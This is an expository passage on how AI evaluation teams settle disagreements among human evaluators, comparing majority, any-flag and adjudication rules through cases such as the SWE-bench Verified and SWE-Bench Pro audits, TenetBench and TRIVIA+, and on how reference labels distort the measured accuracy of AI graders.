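The minority view wins in 10.4% of panel votes. In another 38.4%, one panel member holds it and loses 2–1. In the remaining 51.2%, nobody on the panel holds it and the vote is 3–0 for "not offensive". With a larger panel, the minority view would win even less often. An any-flag rule with three evaluators would record the objection 48.8% of the time, but it would also record every mistaken objection.

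These figures assume a new random panel for each item. If the same three evaluators judge every item and their views don't change, the minority view has a 10.4% chance of deciding every item of this kind, and otherwise it decides none. A project with a fixed panel could therefore produce very consistent labels that depend on who happened to join the panel.

Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, studied what majority labels leave out of two collections of posts labelled for sexism. In one collection, three evaluators labelled each post using 11 detailed categories of sexism. Five less obvious categories, including backhanded compliments and condescending advice, made up 10.9% of the majority labels but 26.1% of the labels chosen by the fewest evaluators.

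Choosing the least popular label on each post favours rare categories, which may account for much of this gap. Experts used the five categories for 12.0% of their labels, much closer to the majority's figure.

The researchers also sampled 100 disputed posts from each collection, and an expert judged whether the minority label was defensible or just noise. The standard was generous, since a label counted as defensible if someone could explain and justify it. The expert found the minority label defensible for 76% of posts in the collection with three evaluators and 69% in the other. In the collection with three evaluators, most defensible disagreements arose because a post fitted several categories and people could choose only one. Allowing several labels would resolve many of these without anyone deciding whose values should prevail.

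Majority labels can also affect the AI models trained on them. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models, which score responses so that a chatbot can learn to produce higher-scoring ones. They then tested whether small differences in score identified the pairs of responses that had strongly divided people. The models trained on majority labels had AUCs of 0.46 and 0.48 on the two collections, slightly worse than guessing (0.5). Training the same kind of model on every individual vote did not help, with AUCs of 0.44 and 0.49. Models that also represented disagreement, by predicting a range of scores for each response, did better, at 0.58 to 0.65.

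### Recording opinions or applying a standard

Researchers disagree about whether to preserve minority labels, but those cited here all object to treating a dissenting vote as a mistake without evidence. According to Davani and colleagues, Valerio Basile and colleagues argued in 2021 that disagreement is informative even on objective tasks. Barbara Plank, a co-author of *VariErr NLI*, introduced the term "human label variation" in 2022 for differences that can have valid reasons. *Dealing with Disagreements*, which Aida Davani led before D3CODE, proposed training a model to predict each evaluator's label separately. Pandya and colleagues recommend checking which labels a majority vote would suppress before adopting it.

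The opposing argument is that many projects need everyone to apply the same rule. If a company's policy forbids a certain kind of reply, an evaluator's job is to say whether a given reply breaks the policy, whatever their own opinion. A split vote then means somebody misapplied the policy or the policy is unclear.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that two approaches to labelling are legitimate but serve different purposes. In the *descriptive* approach, researchers ask people for their own views and record the differences, while in the *prescriptive* approach they ask people to apply one written standard. Röttger and colleagues recommend choosing one approach before labelling starts, because otherwise the labels neither capture the range of opinion nor reflect any standard consistently.

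To compare the approaches, the researchers randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20. All of them labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group gave personal opinions, one received a short definition of hate speech, and one received the definition with detailed guidelines. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how often a panel of three from each group would split, based on the relationship between pairwise agreement and unanimity.

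| Instructions | Pairwise agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Expected split votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give your personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 | 39% |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | 41% |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 9% |

Detailed guidelines prevented about three quarters of the split votes, which supports the claim that better instructions can resolve many disagreements, even on a sensitive topic. The short definition did not help. People who received it disagreed about much the same posts as people who gave personal opinions, so they were probably using their own judgment too. Teams that give evaluators one sentence of instructions and take a majority vote may be measuring opinion without realising it.

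Evaluators can reach high agreement even if the guidelines are unfair or no one has changed their mind. The disagreement may have shifted to who writes the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues warn that guidelines can exclude minority views if the people affected have no part in writing them. They also say that anyone can read and challenge written guidelines, which they see as an advantage over an unexplained majority vote.

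Even detailed rules leave room for judgment. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people read the same policy and judged whether AI agents had followed it in 120 customer-service episodes. At first they agreed on only 65% of the episodes. Agreement later rose to 74%, but kappa stayed at 0.31 because both people had started calling more episodes compliant, which also raised the agreement expected by chance. They then met and settled the remaining disagreements by going back to the evidence.

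Some teams try to fix their instructions before the main labelling begins. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot items to find gaps in its guidelines, then collected five labels per item. All five labels differed on only about 1% of items, which the researchers took as a sign that unclear guidelines did not cause the remaining disagreements. This is a weak test because all five labels would differ only about 4% of the time even if people chose at random among five possible answers, and an instruction with two plausible readings would usually produce a 3–2 or 4–1 vote. Rewriting a suspect instruction and relabelling the disputed items would be more informative.

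Röttger and colleagues say that the descriptive approach needs dozens or even hundreds of people from the population of interest to give a representative picture of opinion on each item. Even then, some of the disagreement may come from accidental errors.

Under the descriptive approach, a 2–1 vote means that two evaluators hold one opinion and the third holds another. The team should keep the count, because reducing it to a single label discards opinions the team set out to collect. If the exact division matters, the team should ask more people.

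Under the prescriptive approach, a 2–1 vote is a reason to check the written standard. The dissenter may be the only person who applied it correctly, in which case the majority label is wrong and the other two evaluators need more training. If the standard does not cover the case, the team should revise it and relabel similar items. Majority voting can still reduce errors from occasional slips, but it does not fix gaps in the standard.

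The choice between the crowd's judgment and the experts' standard can change the result of a safety evaluation. The DICES crowd's majority is the relevant label for describing what that crowd considered safe, but by the experts' standard it wrongly passes 30% of the conversations.

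## Records of practice: how published evaluations settle split votes

When evaluators disagree, a team can record the majority's answer, ask somebody else to decide, treat one objection as decisive, or drop the item. Each of these methods appears in published evaluations, but many don't state which one they used.

### What surveys of published work report

Klie and colleagues surveyed 591 dataset papers, about 200 of which needed to combine several people's labels into a final one. Majority voting was the most common method (34%), while 14% had someone settle the labels by hand. Some teams (8%) used majority voting but called in extra workers or experts to break ties. Only two papers used the Dawid–Skene model. Nearly half (46%) described their method unclearly or not at all.

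To save money, some projects collect one label for most items and repeat the labelling only on a subset, to calculate agreement. Of the 288 agreement figures that Klie and colleagues recorded, 91 came from subsets, with a median size of 200 items. In such a dataset, a high agreement figure suggests that a second evaluator would usually give the same label, but most of the labels were not decided by a majority vote.

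In a newer survey, Mei and colleagues read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer AI-written texts. Three was the most common number of evaluators (32% of the papers that gave a number), followed by two (20%). Only about 30% of the papers explained how they resolved disagreements. Of these, 38% used a majority vote, 24% averaged the scores and 17% had the evaluators reach a consensus. So about one paper in nine reported using a majority vote, although others may have used one without saying so.

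Even careful readers can struggle to work out how a team settled disagreements. Kunilovskaya and colleagues had pairs of researchers independently classify the method used in 71 labelling tasks, and the paired researchers chose the same category for 79% of the tasks (Krippendorff's alpha 0.52).

*Revisiting NLI* (2025) follows the ordinary procedure and describes it clearly. Five evaluators checked AI models' answers to 3,000 questions. Each judged 1,800 answers, so every answer received three judgments, and the majority label became the reference for testing automatic scoring methods.

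### Three rules applied to the same votes

Suppose three reviewers check items for faults. Each independently catches a real fault with probability 0.8 and raises a false alarm on a sound item with probability 0.1. The team could call an item faulty if anyone flags it (any-flag), if at least two do (majority), or only if all three do (unanimity).

Under the any-flag rule, a faulty item passes only if all three reviewers miss the fault, which has probability 0.2³ = 0.008. But a sound item passes only if none of the three flags it, which has probability 0.9³ = 0.729. The last two columns of the table assume 1,000 items, of which 200 are faulty.

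| Flags needed | Faults caught | Sound items wrongly flagged | Faults left in (of 200) | Sound items lost (of 800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99.2% | 27.1% | 2 | 217 |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 2.8% | 21 | 22 |
| Three of three | 51.2% | 0.1% | 98 | 1 |

The best rule depends on how bad each of the two errors is relative to the other. Switching from majority voting to the any-flag rule changes the outcome only for items with exactly one flag. In this example, the switch removes 19 more faulty items but also 194 more sound ones, so it is worthwhile only if leaving in a fault is more than 10 times as bad as losing a sound item. Switching from majority voting to unanimity keeps the items with exactly two flags, of which 22 are sound and 77 are faulty. That is worthwhile only if losing a sound item is at least 3.6 times as bad as leaving in a fault. Between these two thresholds,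 majority voting is the best rule.

The any-flag rule is harder to justify when faults are rarer. If 5% of items are faulty, the rule is better than majority voting only when a missed fault does more than 48 times as much harm as a false alarm.

### SWE-bench Verified: one objection removes a task

SWE-bench tests whether AI models can fix real software problems. Each task comes from a resolved issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code and writes a fix, which must pass hidden tests from the original project. Some of these tests are unfair. One required the fix to produce a warning with the exact wording that the project's programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see.

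OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company tried to remove flawed tasks. It had 93 experienced Python developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three developers per task. Each developer first had to pass a test based on tasks that the company's engineers had labelled. The developers rated from 0 to 3 how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid fixes. A rating of 2 or 3 meant that the task should be removed.

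OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings for each task, so one developer could flag a problem even if the other two disagreed. It explained that reviewers easily miss problems and that the problems can be ambiguous. At least one developer flagged a vague issue description in 38.3% of tasks and unfair tests in 61.1%. Counting other major problems too, the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. About 540 remained, and 500 of these became SWE-bench Verified.

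OpenAI acknowledged that the rule would discard some good tasks. If the developers had the same error rates as the reviewers in the example above, about 57% of the original tasks were faulty, and about one in six of the removed tasks was sound. With those error rates, majority voting would have removed 52% of the tasks instead of 68%.

The company could discard some sound tasks because it had more than it needed, but any faulty task it kept would count against every model tested later. After the screening, the best score of GPT-4o, then a leading model, rose from 16% to 33.2%. Average scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the screening had done more than remove harder tasks.

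### Faults that three reviewers passed

At the error rates in the example, only about 7 of the 500 surviving tasks would still be faulty. A later audit, reported in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), found many more. It covered 138 of the 500 tasks, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they flagged.

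The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required specific code details that a correct fix did not need. In 26, the tests checked for functions that the description did not specify. The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which are notes in code about what kind of data it expects. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a model could solve the problem correctly and still fail because it gave its function another name. To notice this, a reviewer has to check that the tests match the requested behaviour and also think of a valid solution that differs from the original programmer's.

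A single severe rating would have removed a task, so all 82 faulty tasks had passed the first review 3–0. At least 16.4% of the benchmark is therefore faulty, and the share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

Three reviewers making independent mistakes would be unlikely to miss as many as 82 faulty tasks. The first review removed about 1,160 tasks. Even if all of them were faulty, the 82 it missed would be 6.6% of all the faulty tasks. For three independent reviewers to all miss 6.6% of the faults, each would have to miss about 40% alone, since 0.4³ is 0.064. More likely, some faults were easy to spot and others were hard for all three reviewers. A fourth reviewer with the same instructions might have missed many of the hard ones too.

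The 59.4% rate does not apply to all 500 tasks, because it comes from tasks that a model often failed. Tests that reject correct fixes make models fail, so these tasks are more likely to be faulty. The first review may not have overlooked all 82 either. A developer may have noticed a problem and rated it 1, for minor, while the later engineers considered it serious. OpenAI released the original ratings, so other researchers can check how many of the tasks had such warnings.

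The audit checked flagged tasks a second time, whereas the first review treated a flag as final. The second check was needed because, with six reviewers at the example's error rates, at least one would raise a false alarm on 47% of sound tasks. A team can use the same approach with smaller panels. If three reviewers screen every item and a new panel of three votes on whatever anyone flags, the two stages together catch 88.9% of faults and wrongly remove 0.8% of sound items. A single majority vote of three catches 89.6% but wrongly removes 2.8%. These figures hold only if reviewers err independently, and the second panel cannot catch a fault that the whole first panel missed.

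### SWE-Bench Pro: five engineers per task

After the audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks, but it later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. An automated filter examined the benchmark's 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then examined the flagged tasks.

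In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each task. They formed an independent view before seeing the automated analysis, and escalated disagreements and uncertain cases for further review. They judged 249 tasks broken (34.1%). Overall, the company estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

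"Not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any of the 286 tasks. This is strong agreement, because votes against a task could have been split among several kinds of fault, letting "not broken" come first. However, the engineers saw the automated analysis before choosing their labels, so it may have influenced them. The company counted only 249 of the tasks as broken. It does not explain why the other 37 were not counted, or give the exact rule that turned five engineers' labels and severity ratings into a verdict.

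The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. The SWE-bench Verified audit was poorly suited to finding this fault, because lenient tests do not make a model fail. Some of the 362 tasks it left out may therefore have tests that are too lenient.

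The Pro audit cannot show how often three people miss the same fault, because OpenAI did not compare its results with an earlier panel's votes. The audit also covered only the flagged tasks, so both totals leave out any faults in the other 445. But the two groups examined the same tasks and reached different totals, 200 and 249, which shows that a benchmark's apparent fault rate depends partly on who reviews it.

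### Clinicians judging replies to people in distress

Whether a chatbot replied well to someone in a mental health crisis is partly a professional judgment, while whether a test rejects a correct fix is largely a question of fact. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies from different models about severe symptoms such as psychosis; self-harm and suicide; and emotional reliance on AI. The updated GPT-5 model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, depending on the topic.

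The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI acknowledges that experts sometimes disagree about the best response, but it does not report how many clinicians judged each reply or how it settled their disagreements. The companion *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also omits these details, because its scores come from AI graders.

The agreement range is hard to interpret without these details. If it describes pairs of clinicians, panels of three would have split on about 35% to 44% of replies, compared with only 23% to 29% if it is the share of unanimous votes by such panels. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also depends on how often the clinicians rated replies desirable. With 71% to 77% pairwise agreement, kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54 if they rated half the replies desirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they rated 80% desirable.

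Disagreement of this size does not necessarily undermine the reported improvement. Suppose a model's true rate of undesired replies falls from 40% to 20%, and panels of three decide by majority, with each member right 80% of the time. The measured rate would fall from 42% to 26%, a reduction of 38% rather than the true 50%. Random errors that affect both models equally therefore tend to make an improvement look smaller. Errors that favour the newer model could make it look larger, for example if clinicians recognise that model's style and expect it to be better.

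A company that wants to find and correct dangerous replies could apply a different rule to the same votes and review again any reply that at least one psychiatrist flags. Missing a dangerous reply to a suicidal person is far worse than doing an extra review. But if the company used this any-flag rule to estimate how often the model fails, it would count every false alarm as a failure.

### One set of votes, three violation rates

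*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI models help professionals such as notaries and doctors break their codes of ethics. Each request that conflicts with a rule has a legitimate counterpart with the same setting and people. Models can still break the rule when answering the legitimate version, so the researchers measured how often they did so.

Three specialists independently judged 660 answers to legitimate requests, and an adjudicator ruled on disputed cases. The researchers then calculated the violation rate in three ways.

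| How the votes became a rate | Violations |
|---|---|
| Count every specialist's rating separately | 21.25% |
| Majority label, with the adjudicator only breaking ties | 18.94% |
| Adjudicator's label in disputed cases | 13.64% |

The majority found violations in 125 answers, but the count fell to 90 after adjudication. The adjudicator therefore overturned at least 35 violations that two of the three specialists had found. For the same answers, majority voting gives a violation rate more than a third higher than adjudication does.

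The choice of rule affects the result here about as much as the choice of tasks. The uncertainty interval for the adjudicated rate, which reflects how much the rate might vary with a different sample of tasks, runs from 8.8% to 18.9%, and the majority-vote rate lies just above it. A reader who saw only the adjudicated rate and its interval would not know that another reasonable way of counting the same votes gave a result outside that interval.

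We cannot tell from these figures which rate is closest to the truth. The adjudicator may have understood the codes better than the specialists or may have been more lenient. Across the whole study, including requests that did conflict with a rule, all three specialists agreed on 75% of answers when judging violations. One person therefore influenced a quarter of these labels, which Anichkov and colleagues describe as a drawback of adjudication. Having a second adjudicator independently settle the same disputes would show how much the result depends on the first.

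Adjudication can make results more lenient or more severe. In the earlier study of retinal photographs, most grades that changed after discussion became more severe. In TenetBench, the adjudicator's decisions reduced the number of violations. A team therefore cannot tell whether majority voting overestimates or underestimates faults without checking its own material.

### Adding evaluators after a disagreement

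A team can collect more votes on the items that divide its evaluators instead of giving one person the final say. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, did this for part of TRIVIA+, a benchmark of AI answers to questions about supplied documents. A *hallucination* here is a claim that the documents contradict or do not support. Checking for hallucinations is tiring because the documents can be up to 94,000 characters long.

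For the first third of the data, the team labelled each sentence of an answer in up to three steps:

1. Two evaluators label the sentence.
2. If they disagree, two more evaluators label it.
3. If fewer than three of the four labels match, another two evaluators label it.

On a yes/no question, this procedure stops only when one answer leads by two votes (2–0, 3–1 or 4–2) or after six votes. By List's rule for independent evaluators of known accuracy, these three results are equally strong evidence. After two rounds of training, individual evaluators in this project were right about 77% of the time. At that accuracy, a two-vote lead would be right 92% of the time, compared with 77% for a 2–1 vote, and about 4% of items would still be tied at 3–3 after six votes.

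The procedure is weakest at its first step, where checking ends if two labels match. In the team's tests, labels on which two evaluators agreed were right 89% of the time. TRIVIA+ had four possible labels, so the expected figure for independent evaluators with evenly spread errors was 97%. Even on a yes/no question, it would have been 92%. The evaluators therefore probably shared some errors, which an occasional third vote on agreed items would help to reveal.

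For the remaining two thirds of the data, Chen and colleagues used the Dawid–Skene model to identify several of the less accurate evaluators, removed them, and used ordinary panels of three. The benchmark therefore mixes labels from two procedures. A 2–1 vote could settle a label in the second part, while the first procedure required more votes after such a split. But the second part also had a better group of evaluators, so it isn't clear which labels are more accurate.

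To label whole answers, the team used the usual strict definition of faithfulness, under which an answer is unfaithful if even one sentence is labelled "contradicted" or "not mentioned". Longer answers are therefore more likely to be wrongly labelled unfaithful. If each faithful sentence had an independent 5% chance of wrongly receiving one of these labels, about 40% of faithful ten-sentence answers would count as unfaithful. Chen and colleagues planned to release the sentence labels too, so that other researchers could combine them differently.

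### Matching the rule to the purpose

These cases suggest different rules for different purposes.

| Purpose | Error to avoid most | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choose test tasks from a large pool | Keeping a faulty task | Remove a task after one objection |
| Confirm that a published task is broken | Condemning a sound task | Let one objection start a second review |
| Estimate how often a model fails | Counting too many or too few failures | Majority vote, corrected with items whose answers are known |
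| Apply a professional standard | Misreading the standard | Adjudication by experts, with the original votes kept |
| Describe what people think | Hiding a minority opinion | Report the vote shares |

The correction in the third row is for the inflated failure rates that majority voting produces when failures are rare. With the three reviewers from the earlier example, a true rate of 5% would appear as 7.1%. If the team knows how often the majority catches a failure (89.6%) and flags a good output (2.8%), it can recover the true figure:

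true failure rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.071 − 0.028) / (0.896 − 0.028), or about 5%. This corrects the overall rate but cannot identify which labels are wrong. It also fails if the items with known answers are easier than the rest.

Teams should choose the rule before they see the results. Otherwise, a team with votes like those in TenetBench could pick whichever of the three rates suited it best. Where several rules are defensible, publishing the result under each shows readers how much the choice matters.

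### What to publish

Readers need to know the panel size and the decision rule to understand a reported label. The rule should cover ties, dropped items and cases sent to an adjudicator. The clinicians' agreement range is ambiguous because these details are missing. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also recommend publishing the evaluators' instructions, training, expertise, pay and recruitment.

The share of items with unanimous votes limits how much the rule for settling split votes could affect the labels. If panels are unanimous on 75% of items and the team accepts those labels, the rule can change at most 25% of the labels. For a yes/no question, this share also limits how far an overall rate could move. If panels unanimously call 10% of outputs faulty and split on another 20%, the reported failure rate could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, depending on the rule.

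Publishing the raw votes also lets others apply a different rule. A researcher could use the ratings from SWE-bench Verified, for example, to see which removed tasks had only one objection.

Raw votes cannot reveal faults that every evaluator missed, so to find them a team has to recheck a random sample that includes unanimous items. Only 18% of the papers with human labelling in Klie and colleagues' survey reported an error rate, and the survey recommends checking at least 500 items.

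A recheck can be wrong too. TACRED's creators inspected 300 items from the dataset, which covers relations between people and organisations, and estimated that 6.7% of the labels were wrong. Other researchers later inspected every item and put the figure at 23.9%. Klie and colleagues use this case to argue for larger samples, but random sampling of 300 items would typically shift the estimate by only about 3 percentage points. The two groups probably differed in what they counted as an error, so a team that publishes an error rate should also publish the standard its checkers used.

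## Scoring AI graders against majority labels

Teams usually test an AI grader by running it on outputs that people have already judged and reporting how often its labels match the majority labels, as Henestrosa and colleagues did. Reports often call this match rate the grader's "accuracy", but it also depends on how good the majority labels are.

### How the reference changes the score

Suppose a yes/no question has a correct answer, the grader finds it with probability *g*, and the reference label is correct with probability *r*. If their errors are independent, they match when both are right or both are wrong:

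agreement = *g* × *r* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *r*)

If a grader is right 90% of the time and a single evaluator is right 80% of the time, they agree on 74% of items (both are right on 72% and both are wrong on 2%). The majority label of three such evaluators is right 89.6% of the time, and the grader matches it on about 82% of items. If the team keeps only unanimous items, the grader matches the label on 89% of them.

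| Grader's true accuracy | Matches one evaluator | Matches majority of three | Matches unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 66% | 69% |
| 80% | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| 90% | 74% | 82% | 89% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 98% |

When a panel's majority label is wrong on 10% of items, even a flawless grader scored against those labels appears to fail on that 10%.

Comparing a grader with a panel member can also be misleading, because the member's own vote helped choose the majority label. A member of this panel matches the label on 84% of items, because they always match when the vote is unanimous and match two times in three when it splits. The grader matches on 82%, although it is right more often than the panel member. A new evaluator with the same accuracy as the panel member, 0.8, but whose vote did not count, would match on only 74%.

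Shared errors also distort the ranking of graders. If the majority label is right on 90% of items, a grader that is right on 95% and errs independently would match it on 86%. A grader that is right on only 85%, but makes every mistake the majority makes plus some of its own, would match it on 95% and look far better.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per study. The three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled the texts independently, and 13 language models followed the same written instructions. Comparing the same model answers with the human majority label instead of individual human labels raised the models' agreement by an average of 0.08 in Krippendorff's alpha.

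Pooling the AI labels had a similar effect. The models' majority vote agreed with individual people more closely than the average model did, by 0.07. Thirteen models therefore gained no more from voting than three people did, which fits Kohli's finding that AI graders share many errors. Nakamura and colleagues caution that higher agreement does not always mean more accurate labels, because a majority vote can override a defensible minority reading.

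The gap was larger in *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark covering 13 language settings. Ten people per item judged whether AI responses broke a given rule. The benchmark's labels, which came from five AI models, matched individual votes 72.6% of the time and the majority label 82.7% of the time, even though the researchers counted 5–5 ties as mismatches. The same labels could therefore look mediocre or fairly good, depending on which figure is quoted. Both figures may overstate agreement, because the researchers had discarded every item on which fewer than four of the five models agreed.

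### What happens when split items are dropped

Some teams test graders only on unanimous items because those labels are more trustworthy. When fewer reference labels are wrong, a grader's agreement with them is closer to its true accuracy, as the last column of the table shows. But the table's figures are for items that are all equally hard. If difficulty varies, dropping split items also removes many of the cases on which the grader is most likely to fail.

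In the earlier example, evaluators are right 95% of the time on the easier half of the items and 65% on the harder half. A grader that is right 98% and 70% of the time on the same halves has an overall accuracy of 84%. Panels of three are unanimous on about 86% of the easier items but only 32% of the harder ones, so the easier items make up 73% of the unanimous set. The grader's true accuracy on that set is 90%, six points above its overall accuracy, only because the set has a larger share of easier items.

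Scoring only the unanimous items also makes the differences between graders look smaller. If a second grader did equally well on the easier items but was right on 85% of the harder ones, it would lead by 7.5 points overall but by only about 4 on the unanimous items.

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) measured how AI graders' performance varies with human agreement. Professional scriptwriters wrote dialogues, and AI models proposed the next turn at each point. Five people rated how similar each proposed turn was to the scriptwriter's version in content and style. They also rated whether it was a reasonable reply. All five agreed on only about 25% of items. The study then measured how well AI graders matched the panel's most common rating.

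| Human votes for the most common rating | Grader using a 1–5 scale | Grader answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Three or four of five | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All five | 0.63 | 0.93 |

A team that kept only the unanimous items would report 0.63 or 0.93 after discarding three quarters of its data. The remaining quarter probably contains too many easy items, because people agreed with one another most on the two kinds of control turn the researchers had added, a random reply and a rephrased copy of the scriptwriter's own.

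Human disagreement does not explain all the mismatches. The grader using the 1–5 scale scored only 0.63 even where five people had given the same rating. It may have made mistakes, or it may have used the scale differently, for example by consistently rating outputs one point lower than people did.

Comparing a grader with the same panel that defines the easy items mixes two effects, because unanimous labels are both easier to match and more often right. Nakamura and colleagues separated these effects by setting aside one of the three human labels for each text. They called a text clear if the other two people agreed and ambiguous if they did not, then compared the models' labels with the third person's. They repeated this for each person. In the seven studies where people agreed most, the models matched the third person on about 89% of clear texts but only 66% of ambiguous ones. The two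 figures would have been the same if all the texts had been equally hard and everyone's errors independent. The texts that divided people were harder for the models to label as a person would.

Filtering can work by removing items with doubtful labels rather than hard items. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) instructed AI agents to handle the same customer-service task better or worse on one criterion, such as friendliness, and labelled the version with the better instruction as the better one. Panels of three people compared 150 of these pairs and were unanimous on 51%. The label matched the human majority on 73.3% of the pairs. The match rose to 84.6% after the removal of 46 pairs on which at least one of two AI judges disagreed with the label.

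On the 46 discarded pairs, the constructed label matched the majority only 22 times, about what chance would give. Yet evaluators were almost as confident about the full set as about the pairs that remained (1.49 versus 1.51 on a scale from 0 to 2), and their agreement with one another rose only slightly after filtering. The filter therefore seems to have removed mainly pairs with bad labels, such as those where the agent had not followed its instruction, rather than pairs that people found difficult. The remaining mismatches may not all be label errors. Evaluators who are each right 80% of the time would split their votes about as often as these panels did, and their majority would match a perfect label only 90% of the time.

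### When an evaluator finds two answers acceptable

An evaluator asked whether a comment is toxic may think that "yes" and "no" are both reasonable, depending on how they read the comment or the question. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Unlike disagreement between people, it can occur within one person. Most evaluation forms hide it by requiring a single answer, a format called *forced choice*.

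Forcing evaluators and graders to choose one label can give a good grader a low score. For example, 20 of 100 comments might reasonably be labelled either "toxic" or "not toxic". The human evaluators recognise this but give the writer the benefit of the doubt and label all 20 "not toxic". One grader judges every comment as they do, including which ones are ambiguous, but chooses "toxic" when in doubt, so it matches the human labels on 80 comments. A second grader misjudges 8 of the 80 clear comments but chooses "not toxic" when in doubt, so it matches on 92. The usual test, agreement with the human labels, would select the second grader even though it understands the comments less well.

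Guerdan and colleagues propose asking people and AI graders to mark every answer they consider reasonable. For a yes/no question, a response can be "yes", "no", or both. The team then calculates how often each answer appears among the responses to each item.

Suppose 50% of evaluators mark only "toxic", 20% mark only "not toxic" and 30% mark both. Then 80% marked "toxic" and 50% marked "not toxic", with those who marked both counted in each figure. The team can compare these figures with the grader's own by averaging the squared differences.

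Under forced choice, 65% of the same evaluators would vote "toxic" if those who found both answers reasonable chose at random, 50% if they always chose "not toxic", and 80% if they always chose "toxic". A team could not recover the full responses from these votes afterwards, because a 65% vote could equally come from evaluators who had no doubts. Guerdan and colleagues prove that full responses can be recovered from forced choices only if the instructions give every kind of doubt its own answer. For a yes/no question, adding "maybe" and telling evaluators to use it when both answers are reasonable would do this.

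In experiments with eight commercial language models as graders on 11 rating tasks, the grader that ranked best under forced choice performed up to 30% worse than the one chosen using all acceptable answers. In one toxicity task, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small second to last under forced choice, but Mistral Small ranked first when all acceptable answers were used. These models are old now, but the problem lies in the test and would affect newer graders in the same way.

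The 30% loss is the largest, not a typical one, and it is measured by treating the full sets of acceptable answers as the right standard. That standard suits a team whose grader will serve several purposes, such as helping a moderator remove any comment that is toxic on some reasonable reading and helping a researcher count only the clear cases. It is less obviously right when everyone has to settle doubtful cases in the same way. The team could then write a rule for those cases into the human evaluators' instructions and give the grader the same rule.

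### Alternatives to a single reference label

Another option is to compare the grader's distribution of answers with the panel's. If 60% of people prefer one response, a grader that favours it in 60% of repeated runs represents opinion better than one that favours it every time, although the second would match the majority label more often. This comparison needs large panels. Even if a grader reproduced a 60–40 split in opinion exactly, its vote share would differ from that of a random panel of three by an average of 23 percentage points. Guerdan and colleagues add that distributions of forced choices still mix people's views of an item with their habits in doubtful cases.

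With panels of three, it is more practical to report the grader's scores separately for unanimous and split items, with the number of each. Readers can then see whether a high overall score comes from a grader that handles difficult items or from a sample with few of them. The score on split items needs careful reading because a 2–1 label is a weak reference. In the simple model, a grader with 90% accuracy would match only 74% of these labels, even if the split items were no harder than the others.

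Nakamura and colleagues go further and do not assign ambiguous texts a label. They report a range for how common a category is, counting the ambiguous texts first as outside it and then as inside it, like the range of failure rates that split votes allow. To find the ambiguous texts without checking every text by hand, they look for disagreement between AI models, then correct the estimate by hand-checking a random subset.

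There is some evidence that agreement among the models is a useful signal. Subject specialists labelled texts from two of the studies and agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed most, but only 60% on texts where the models agreed least. The samples were small (20 texts per study), and a mistake that all the models made would not show up as disagreement.

This ambiguity may also come from the instructions. For one task, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, which raised agreement (alpha) between people from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several of the stronger models then agreed with people at 0.54 to 0.64, but two small models did worse with the longer instructions. A grader's poor score can therefore be a reason to rewrite the question before looking for another grader.

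### Could the grader replace a panel member?

In 2025, Nitay Calderon and colleagues proposed a statistical test of whether a grader can do an evaluator's job. A team using it sets one evaluator aside and measures how well that person's labels match those of the remaining evaluators. It then measures the grader against the same remaining evaluators, and repeats the comparison with each person set aside in turn. The grader passes if it usually does at least as well as the person it would replace.

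This removes the advantage that panel members get from having voted on the reference label. In the earlier example, the grader, with accuracy 0.9, matches each remaining evaluator 74% of the time, while the person set aside, with accuracy 0.8, matches them 68% of the time. The grader now scores higher, as it should, whereas against the full panel's majority label it scored slightly lower than the people it was meant to replace.

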